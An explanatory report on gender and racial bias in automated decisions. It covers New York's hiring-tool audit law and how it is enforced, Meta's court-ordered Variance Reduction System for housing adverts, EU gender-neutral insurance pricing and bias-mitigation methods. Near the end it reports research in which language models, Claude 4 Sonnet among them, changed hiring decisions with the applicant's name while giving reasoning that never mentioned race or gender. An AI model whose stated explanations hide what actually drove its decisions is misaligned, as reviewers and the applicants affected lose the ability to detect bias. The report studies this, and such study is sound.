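The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios for sex, race and their combinations below 0.80. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer in the students' sample had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

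Selective publication is the most likely explanation, though probably not the only one. Pooling averages the worst employers' results with those of others, comparing scores with the median can hide gaps at the top, and the reports left out 20% of the ratios under the 2% exclusion. Vendors also know about the four-fifths rule and may design their tools to pass it. The 386 ratios are therefore not good evidence that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair.

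### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. In its reviews, the department had used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the help available from the city's technology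 office.

The 17 are only potential violations, and the department has declined to investigate them all fully. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so all of them had made some effort to comply. The review could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool and published no audit.

The city relied on complaints about those employers, and it had received two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system with 12 calls to 311, the city's information line, and only three were routed correctly. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

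Better call handling would help, but a rejected applicant who has received no notice usually can't know that a tool scored her, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score, so the employers that break the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach".

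The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring given how it had looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to train its staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to research why it received so few complaints.

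### Has enforcement changed in 2026?

The department has more money and a more aggressive leader. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner early in the year. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division that can support complex investigations. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing city laws.

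There is much less public evidence that the department is enforcing Local Law 144. Levine's early priorities also include personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which affect far more people. In August, a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the development employers needed to know about. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the failures people can report and links to an online form, but it still refers to the original rule and guidance. The City Council has passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

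If Levine brings cases, the best place to start would be with employers that have published nothing. *Null Compliance* said that the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it.

### Why an employer might prefer the fine

Suppose an audit gives a hiring tool an impact ratio of 0.65 for women. If the employer publishes the figure, any rejected woman can show it to a lawyer. If the employer doesn't publish it, the employer risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A class action could cost far more, and the chance of a fine has so far been tiny. The employer can also avoid the choice by giving the tool slightly less weight, or claiming to, and then deciding that the law no longer applies.

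*Null Compliance* recommends removing most of this discretion. Under its proposal, the law would cover any system that turns data about applicants into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and employers would send their audits to a central repository in a standard format. These changes would fix a lot, but the city could go further and require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool. Failing to declare would then itself be a violation, and an inspector could prove that a declaration was false.

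The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. One option is a safe harbour, which would stop anyone from using a published audit against the employer that published it. Employers would have less reason to hide their audits, but rejected applicants would lose the best evidence they are likely to get. Another option is a minimum ratio, so that a bad audit would have consequences. It would also give employers a stronger reason to avoid being covered by the law, so it makes sense only after the city has closed the loopholes.

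Another criticism is that the audit measures the wrong thing. In a public comment to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, one critic objected that it treats any difference between groups as bias and ignores whether the scores are valid. As the earlier examples showed, an accurate tool can have a low ratio, and a tool that scores people at random can have a perfect one. This is a serious objection to using the ratio alone to decide whether a tool is biased. It is a weaker objection to publishing the ratio, since a low one may prompt someone to ask whether the tool measures skill.

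The ratio also covers only one stage of hiring. A tool could pass women and men at the same rate, and managers could then turn down the women at interview. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out, a tool's output doesn't show who was offered a job. They also note that auditors depend on data from the company they are auditing. They suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, running each system themselves to check the data. Their firm sells audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the idea is sensible, and tax authorities work in much the same way.

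### Measurements where there were none

Defenders of the law can reply that no employer had to measure any of this before 2023. There are now hundreds of published ratios, auditors who know how to produce them, and employers that have had to find out what their software does. *Null Compliance* strongly criticizes the law's design but credits it with these first steps. It argues that the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers stop, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool at all.

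There is a little evidence of this. One employer told the researchers that it chose not to use its hiring tools for jobs in New York City. That reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but women gain only if the people who replaced the tools are fairer than the tools were. Nobody knows whether they are, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit human recruiters. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether she would do better with a person. The researchers suggest publishing the same figures for the alternative process, which would cost little for an employer that already records who applied and who got through.

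The defence makes a convincing case for measuring. An employer that discovers a ratio of 0.65 can fix the tool, even if it never tells anyone. But there's no evidence that the law has reduced discrimination, and there can't be under the current rules, because the employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them.

### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes them as the first American standards for independent audits of AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

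An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written before SB 813 passed, describes a new state commission that would write the standards for these assessments. The commission would set a minimum standard for systems that meet California's legal requirements and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceed them. It would also develop procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the registry. New York has nothing comparable, and some of the problems the Comptroller identified there concerned auditors' independence and methods.

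In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the sponsor of SB 813 presented it as a response to the safety risks of powerful AI. Gender bias was not its main purpose, but an assessment of a hiring tool could also cover discrimination, because California law includes the employment regulations described earlier. Neither SB 813 nor the regulations appear to require employers to commission an audit. Employers may still have a reason to, because the regulations count anti-bias testing as evidence, and a test by a registered auditor would probably carry more weight than one the vendor ran itself.

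## What happened when Meta was ordered to reach a numerical target?

New York's law lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever its impact ratio. By contrast, a settlement that a federal court approved in 2022 required Meta to meet agreed figures when it delivered housing adverts in the United States. Meta met them in every compliance report published in 2023 and 2024. In independent tests, its solution also reduced the number of people who saw an advert for the same money.

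### How an advert ends up with mostly women

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but its budget rarely covers everyone in that audience, so Meta's software decides who sees the advert. Whenever there is space for an advert on someone's screen, Meta holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

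total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click, the quality score is worth $0.05, and Meta predicts a 2% chance that a woman will click and a 1% chance that a man will. The advert is worth $0.25 in her auction and $0.15 in his. If the best rival advert is worth $0.20 in both, she sees the landlord's advert and he doesn't, although the landlord never mentioned gender. If every auction had this result, the audience would be entirely female.

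Other advertisers can also skew the audience. If cosmetics companies bid heavily to reach women, an advert that is worth the same for both sexes will lose more auctions for women than for men.

Restricting what advertisers can choose therefore doesn't solve the problem. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, advertisers of housing, jobs or financial products in the US, Canada or Europe cannot select a gender. Meta introduced such limits in the US after a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Imana and colleagues cite a later audit that still found demographic bias in two of Meta's tools for finding audiences.

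### The lawsuit over housing adverts

The US government sued Meta on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing adverts. It was the first federal case about algorithmic bias under that act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The government objected to targeting options based on characteristics such as sex and race, and to a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. It also objected to the algorithm that delivered adverts, which it said relied partly on those characteristics.

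The two sides settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. That was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but Meta also made a more demanding promise to build a system that would bring the audience for each housing advert closer to the audience the advertiser had asked for. In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets, and the Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

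### What "variance" measures

The settlement calls the gap between the two audiences "variance", which is not the usual statistical meaning of the word. For gender, the formula is:

variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's delivered share| + |women's eligible share − women's delivered share|)

An impression is one showing of an advert to one person. Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but men receive 40% of the advert's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

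A group's eligible share depends on both its size and how many adverts its members see. Meta counts the impressions the target audience received from all advertisers in the previous 30 days. If an advertiser targets 1,000 women who each saw 60 adverts and 1,000 men who each saw 40, the women's eligible share is 60%.

Meta uses the gender that users report, which avoids the errors of guessing gender from names, and it leaves out ad impressions for people whose gender it doesn't know. It has to estimate race from surnames and postcodes.

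A 10% variance limit allows a disparity that would fail the four-fifths rule. In the 40/60 example, men receive impressions at two thirds of the women's rate, an impact ratio of 0.67. A variance of 5% would mean a 45/55 split and a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. Like demographic parity, the measure ignores whether women and men are equally interested in the flat.

The share of adverts that had to meet the target rose in stages. By the end of 2023, variance by gender had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. There was no limit for the other 8.3%, so an advert in that group could be shown only to men.

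### How Meta adjusts the bids

Meta responded with the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Once a housing advert is running, the VRS regularly measures who has seen it and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers.

In the landlord's case, the VRS could multiply the bid by 1.6 in the man's auction. The advert would then be worth 1.6 × $10 × 0.01 + $0.05 = $0.21, enough to beat the rival. The VRS could instead multiply the bid by 0.7 in the woman's auction, which would make the advert worth $0.19, and she would stop seeing it. Either change would close the gap between them, but only the first would increase the number of people who see the advert.

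The software that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race. It uses these to predict whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the gaps. The embedding may well contain proxies for gender, since the method could hardly work otherwise. Advertisers can't see the multipliers or what they cost.

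### The reviewer's reports

The settlement required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and pays the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, and each verified that Meta had met its targets. These are the gender results from the first, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and the fifth, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

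| Housing adverts | Variance limit | January–April 2023: target / achieved | May–August 2024: target / achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 10% | 80.6% / 87.6% | 90.2% / 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | 5% | 68.5% / 78.1% | 78.3% / 86.3% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | 10% | 82.6% / 89.7% | 91.7% / 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | 5% | 73.2% / 81.6% | 84.5% / 89.0% |

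Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to the first decimal place in every case. That isn't surprising, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta had supplied for each advert. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer ran no test adverts and had little means of checking the totals. It also received no information about costs.

Guidehouse created artificial users and adverts to test Meta's calculations, and it examined whether small samples or missing data could have turned a failure into a pass. In the 2024 report, the largest possible effect of these problems was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets. The reports are good evidence that Meta met the agreed targets, if its data were accurate. But a compliance rate of 95.1% doesn't show how much of the result was due to the VRS, since some adverts would have met the limit without it.

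### The same advert with and without the system

Imana and colleagues compared adverts with and without the VRS, and did not need Meta's help to do it. Meta applies the VRS to any advert that the advertiser labels as housing, so the researchers took adverts for other things and ran each one twice, once with the label and once without. They avoided real housing adverts because Meta requires the label on those.

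The researchers used six adverts: two for education and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial product. They tested each advert for gender and for race, on three different audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of women and men and of Black and white people. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

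The VRS had little gender variance to correct, since variance was already below 5% without it in 15 of the 18 pairs. The VRS reduced it further in some of those pairs. For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. The experiment therefore shows that the system can correct a large racial gap, but it provides much less evidence about large gender gaps.

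The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience, because only Meta knows how many adverts each group saw. They used the average audience of the adverts with the VRS, which was 45% men and 55% women. This is slightly circular, since it assumes that the system works, but the estimate is supported by Meta's matching of the voter lists to real accounts, which also produced an audience of about 45% men and 55% women.

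The improvement made it more expensive for advertisers to reach people. With the VRS, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. An advert that would have reached 1,000 people for $20 would reach about 900 for the same price.

The VRS corrects for race and gender together, and the racial gaps were much larger, so correcting for gender alone would probably have cost less. The figures also come from small, one-day campaigns, and a landlord who advertises for a month might see a larger or smaller effect. The two copies of each advert went to different people so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore explain some of the difference within a pair.

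### When both women and men lose

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while the other gains nothing. Imana and colleagues looked for it in the six pairs that used the hair-product advert, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In all three gender pairs, the VRS reduced both the number of women and the number of men reached. The same happened to Black and white users in one of the three race pairs. In another, one group lost much of its exposure and the other made no matching gain.

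These results are from a corrected version of the paper, because the original miscalculated the figures for men. They show that the VRS can level down in practice, which nothing in the settlement prevents, but they cover a single advert, so they can't show how often this happens. If a housing advert used to reach 600 women and 400 men and now reaches 450 of each, the gap has closed and 50 more men have seen the advert. The variance would be just as low if it reached 380 of each, but 240 fewer people would have seen it than before.

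Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that total impressions not fall. They also suggest that Meta share the cost, for example by changing how it prices such adverts. Either rule would make it harder to meet the target by lowering bids alone.

### How to meet the target without fixing the problem

The settlement's target is based on impressions, the number of times an advert is shown, rather than the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that shows an advert for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If half the eligible audience is women, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen the advert. Counting the people reached would fix this, and Meta already reports that number to advertisers.

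The target also gives every advert the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore apply the VRS to small adverts but not to the largest ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined almost 33,000 American political adverts on Meta's platforms, assuming that housing adverts vary in size similarly. The target for race lets 19% of adverts exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. The gender target exempts fewer adverts, but the researchers found the same kind of loophole in every target. They present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta did it. Separate targets for small and large adverts would rule it out.

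Variance also doesn't count any skew that the advertiser introduced, because it compares the final audience with the one the advertiser asked for. Advertisers can upload lists of people they want to reach, as the researchers did. If a landlord uploads a list of former tenants and 80% of the eligible impressions belong to men, an audience of 80% men has zero variance. It is reasonable to judge Meta only on what its own algorithm adds, but this doesn't help women who miss housing ads because of the advertiser's targeting.

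### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 into four budgets of $5 and running separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with the VRS, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost of the VRS therefore comes from how Meta built it, and a different design could meet the settlement's aims more cheaply.

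Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If $10 reaches either 500 women or 600 men, spending the same amount on each group produces an audience that is only 45% women. But an advertiser can understand and check this method, which isn't possible with hidden multipliers.

A practical problem with the method is that Meta doesn't let housing advertisers select a gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf, as it already does for other purposes. Meta would then openly sort people by gender and race, and someone might object that this is itself disparate treatment.

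### Did the legal target make a difference?

Meta extended the VRS to American job and credit adverts in October 2023, according to the company's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The settlement didn't require this, and no legal targets applied. Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product advert with the job and credit labels to see whether the VRS worked as well for those categories.

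| Label on the advert | Black users' share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible share was 42%, so only the housing label brought the variance below 10%. The test covered race but not gender, and used one advert on three audiences. Still, it suggests that the number in the settlement mattered, because Meta had the same technology available for all three kinds of advert but got close to the eligible audience only for housing, where a court could enforce a numerical target.

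### After 27 June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether it did, or whether the VRS is still running. Nobody had asked for an extension by November 2025, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the court docket, which shows no filings after January 2023.

Some of Meta's restrictions have outlasted the deadline. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), a July notice to developers who use Meta's advertising tools, still treated housing, jobs and financial products as special categories. The notice doesn't mention the VRS. Those categories limit what an advertiser can choose, but it was the bid adjustments that changed the delivery. Meta also has less reason to fear another lawsuit of this kind because the federal government is retreating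 from disparate impact.

Outsiders could test whether the VRS still works by repeating the experiment. Each pair of adverts cost at most $40, so all 36 pairs would cost no more than $1,440. If the audiences for adverts with the housing label were as skewed as the others, Meta would probably have switched the system off or relaxed it.

### Europe: discrimination found, no target set

In Europe, by contrast, equality bodies ruled on Meta's delivery of job adverts without an agreed measure or target. The Dutch and French cases both began with adverts placed by the campaign group Global Witness. It had taken real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with Berty Bannor by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Bannor is a lawyer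 at Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation that took part in the complaints.

The gaps were far larger than those in the American experiment. If women accounted for half the eligible impressions in France, the variance was 44% for the mechanic adverts, whose audience was 6% women, and 43% for the preschool teacher adverts, whose audience was 93% women. Both would be more than four times the limit for most American housing adverts.

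In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary used an algorithm with a discriminatory effect and had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor says the adverts also went to some age groups more than others. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. If so, the skew wasn't only an accidental result of proxies.

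France's equality regulator reached a similar conclusion that October and gave Meta three months to fix the algorithm, but Meta rejected the decision. Anadolu Ajansı's account of both cases, published a year later, reports no change to the algorithm and no penalty.

Meta's comparison with a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine has some merit. A small garage hiring a mechanic has a limited budget and gains nothing by paying to reach people who will scroll past. If women really are less likely to click on the advert, a balanced audience will bring the garage fewer applicants for its money.

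But anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman on Facebook can't ask to see the mechanic jobs Meta shows to men. Meta's prediction may also be wrong about her. She may be a trained mechanic looking for work, and if the algorithm gives weight to her gender, she is less likely to see the vacancy than a man with the same interests. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off Meta's predictions of relevance for housing, job and credit adverts. That would help people who know about the setting, but many others would never learn what they had missed.

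The American experiment gives some idea of what a European target might cost, though 12% is probably too low, because the VRS had only small gender gaps to close in those tests. Again assuming an evenly split audience, Meta would have to raise women's share of impressions for the French mechanic adverts from 6% to at least 40% to meet the American limit, and somebody would have to pay for the auctions the adverts would otherwise have lost.

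## Can gender bias be removed once it is found?

A developer who finds gender bias in a system can usually reduce it, sometimes without losing any accuracy. Showing that the bias is gone is much harder, because a correction that works on one test often fails on another. Developers can change the data, the training or the scores the system produces. With a language model, they can also change its instructions or edit the numbers inside it.

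### Why withholding gender is weak

Deleting gender from the data is the simplest remedy, but it leaves proxies for gender in place. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, looked for proxies in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme. They replaced the names with placeholders and made every pronoun and title female. Language models trained on the edited letters still predicted the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy.

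That figure means little by itself, because 69% of the letters were about men, so a program that always guessed "man" would have done slightly better. But Alexander and colleagues also used a score that weights women and men equally, and they report that the guesses stayed better than chance even after they removed the most revealing words. "Emotional" and "humanitarian", for example, were more typical of letters about women.

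Withholding gender can make the bias worse. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) trained credit models on an online lender's public data on more than 300,000 borrowers. They simulated three kinds of law. Singapore lets lenders collect and use gender, the EU lets them collect it but not use it in individual loan decisions, and the United States generally forbids both.

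In the data, women were better borrowers than men with the same record, but they tended to have less work experience. Suppose that among applicants with three years' experience, 95% of women and 85% of men would repay, and the lender requires 90%. A model that uses gender approves the women and refuses the men. If the model can't use gender, and 80% of past borrowers were men, it estimates an 87% chance of repayment for everyone (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 95) and refuses them all, including the women, 95% of whom would have repaid.

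Withholding gender from the models increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article by one of the researchers. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, letting lenders use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. This is partly because some other variables are useful only in combination with gender. Without gender, the training procedure built and selected different variables.

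The study measured discrimination as a gap in precision, here the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably held women to a higher standard. But someone who thinks a fair system ignores gender would prefer the model without gender as an input, because it makes the same decision for a woman and a man with the same record. The result also depends on women being better risks than men with the same record. If they were worse risks, a model that used gender would refuse more of them.

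### Europe's ban on gender in insurance prices

The European Union has barred insurers from using gender to set individual customers' prices. EU law used to let them charge women and men different prices if sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. The ban took effect on 21 December 2012 for all new contracts, including car insurance, life insurance and annuities, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* (2012).

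Insurers may still use genuine risk factors that correlate with gender. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) says that they may do so even when this causes indirect discrimination. Engine power is a typical example, because powerful cars cost more to insure and men are more likely to drive them.

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of female and male customers, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive a powerful car. A woman with a small car costs €300 a year to insure. A powerful car adds €100, and being a man adds another €100.

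| Pricing method | Small car | Powerful car | Average man pays | Average woman pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use gender | €300 (woman), €400 (man) | €400 (woman), €500 (man) | €480 | €320 | €160 |
| Delete gender | €320 | €480 | €448 | €352 | €96 |
| Average gender out | €350 | €450 | €430 | €370 | €60 |

When the insurer deletes gender, the surcharge for a powerful car rises from €100 to €160, because most people who drive one are men. A woman with a powerful car therefore pays partly for the risk that men pose. The last row shows a method that the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The insurer calculates prices with gender included, which keeps the car surcharge at €100, and then charges everyone the average cost of gender, €50. The remaining gap of €60 comes entirely from the cars people drive.

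Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared deleting gender with averaging it out on about 37,000 policies that a German car insurer held in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 were paying €129 a year more than comparable women, while women aged 71 to 75 were paying €37 more than comparable men. The two methods gave almost the same prices for middle-aged drivers. The prices differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, who kept part of their discount if the insurer only deleted gender.

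Insurers have a commercial reason to prefer deletion, because it lets some of the information about gender back in and so predicts claims better. Pope and Sydnor's method also requires insurers to record each customer's gender, which may seem at odds with a ban on using it.

### What happened to premiums

The ban is a natural experiment, but not a very clean one. Every EU country introduced it on the same day, so none can serve as a comparison. British insurers had forecast that car insurance would cost women under 26 a quarter more, The Independent reported on the day of the ruling. A study by the comparison website GoCompare covered seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. It found that prices had risen only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9, and that women's premiums overall had fallen by £59, according to Gil-Bazo (2016), in *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for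 women?*

The forecast looks badly wrong, but men's premiums were falling too, so these figures can't show what women would have paid without the ban. GoCompare put the fall for both sexes together at £146. If that is an average over all customers, men's premiums fell much further than women's, as one would expect from the ban.

The gap between the sexes didn't disappear. British men were later paying 27% more than women for car insurance, according to lovemoney's *EU Gender Directive*. The industry attributed this to men having more accidents and driving different vehicles for different distances. Premiums also varied by job. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) describes research by Stephen McDonald, who found that civil engineers, most of them men, paid 13% more than average, and dental nurses, most of them women, paid 10% less. Premiums alone can't show whether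 a job is a real risk factor, as it would be if engineers drove long distances to building sites, or a stand-in for gender.

The ban has been more successful at stopping insurers from using gender directly. In January 2024, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, requested thousands of quotes from an Italian comparison website. When they changed only the driver's gender, the cheapest quote stayed within €5 in 89% of pairs, compared with 98% for pairs of identical requests. For the average of the five cheapest quotes, the figures were 78% and 98%. Gender therefore still seems to affect some prices, but the differences went in both directions and the median was zero. By contrast, changing the driver's birthplace from Milan to Morocco typically added €125 to the cheapest quote.

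Whether such a ban helps women depends on the type of insurance. Irish insurers expected women to pay more for life insurance and less for income protection, according to The Irish Times' *EU gender ruling means women will have to pay more*. In general, withholding gender helps whichever sex had been more expensive to insure.

### Rebalancing the data

A lender that may record gender but not use it in decisions can change its training data by leaving out some of the men or counting the women more than once. In the lending example, training on equal numbers of women and men would raise the estimate for everyone with three years' experience from 87% to 90%, so they would all get loans. The women would get the loans they had been denied, but the lender would also approve the men, 15% of whom won't repay. Leaving out men also wastes data, since a lender with 80 men for every 20 women would have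 to discard 60% of its records to equalize the numbers.

Both versions reduced discrimination in Kelley and colleagues' tests, but with some loss of accuracy or profit. Guessing each applicant's gender from the other data and giving the model the guess worked better, reducing discrimination by almost 70% while raising profit by 0.15%. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, so the law had hidden little by withholding gender.

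Developers can add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence to the training text, so that "he" and "she" appear equally often with every occupation. Zhao and colleagues, who created the WinoBias test, used this method together with edited word embeddings. The combination removed the gap on WinoBias with little effect on the programs' scores on standard tests. But swapping balances only the words on the developer's list. It would turn "chairman" into "chairwoman" but leave "humanitarian" as it is.

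### Adding a fairness constraint in training

Training normally searches for the model with the fewest errors, and it has no reason to avoid a gap that helps it reach that goal. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) quotes the computer scientists Kearns and Roth, who warn that no predictive model will provide gender neutrality "for free". Developers can ask for it by adding a penalty:

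quantity to minimise = error rate + λ × gap between women and men

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 3 points. If λ is 0, training selects the first. If λ is 0.2, the first scores 10 + 2.4 = 12.4 and the second 11 + 0.6 = 11.6, so training selects the second, which has the lower score.

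The penalty applies only to the gap that the developer chose to measure. Closing that gap may widen another, because the metrics conflict when base rates differ. The penalty also relies on the training records, which may be biased or may not represent next year's applicants.

### Changing the thresholds

An employer can't retrain a finished tool it has bought, but can change the score applicants need to be selected. Suppose a cut-off of 70 selects 80% of qualified men and 65% of qualified women. Lowering the cut-off to 66 for women might raise their selection rate to 80% too. Hardt and colleagues proposed such adjustments when they introduced equalised odds. The method is inexpensive and easy to reverse, and anyone can see how large the correction is.

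But the employer needs to know each applicant's gender when it makes the decision, and it will treat a woman and a man who both score 68 differently, which may be unlawful. Meta's bid adjustments avoided using gender openly but were much harder to inspect as a result. A lower cut-off will also let in more unqualified women along with the qualified ones.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

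With a language model, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, which seemed to work well in early tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked under more realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and changed the names and pronouns to suggest that each applicant was a Black or white woman or man. They then had a model decide whether to interview each applicant.

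Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

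These details brought the gaps back, despite the instructions. Interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Among the open models, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew the most, from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller. Meta's text included some phrases about diversity that might have explained the result, but the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted those phrases.

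Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. The explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it gave "Tamika Williams" an interview because her skills from government work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. An employer who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

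Instructions haven't removed bias from computer code either. Chen and colleagues tried four remedies on the decision programs that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote, and bias remained common after all four. They gave the models examples to follow, asked for step-by-step reasoning, combined the two, and had a team of models write, audit and revise each program.

### Further training and Google's popes

Developers can also train a finished model further, for example by rewarding it for giving the same answer whatever the name. This changes the model itself, so it doesn't depend on an employer remembering to include an instruction. But it can overcorrect, which may be why so many of the hiring models tested since 2023 favour women.

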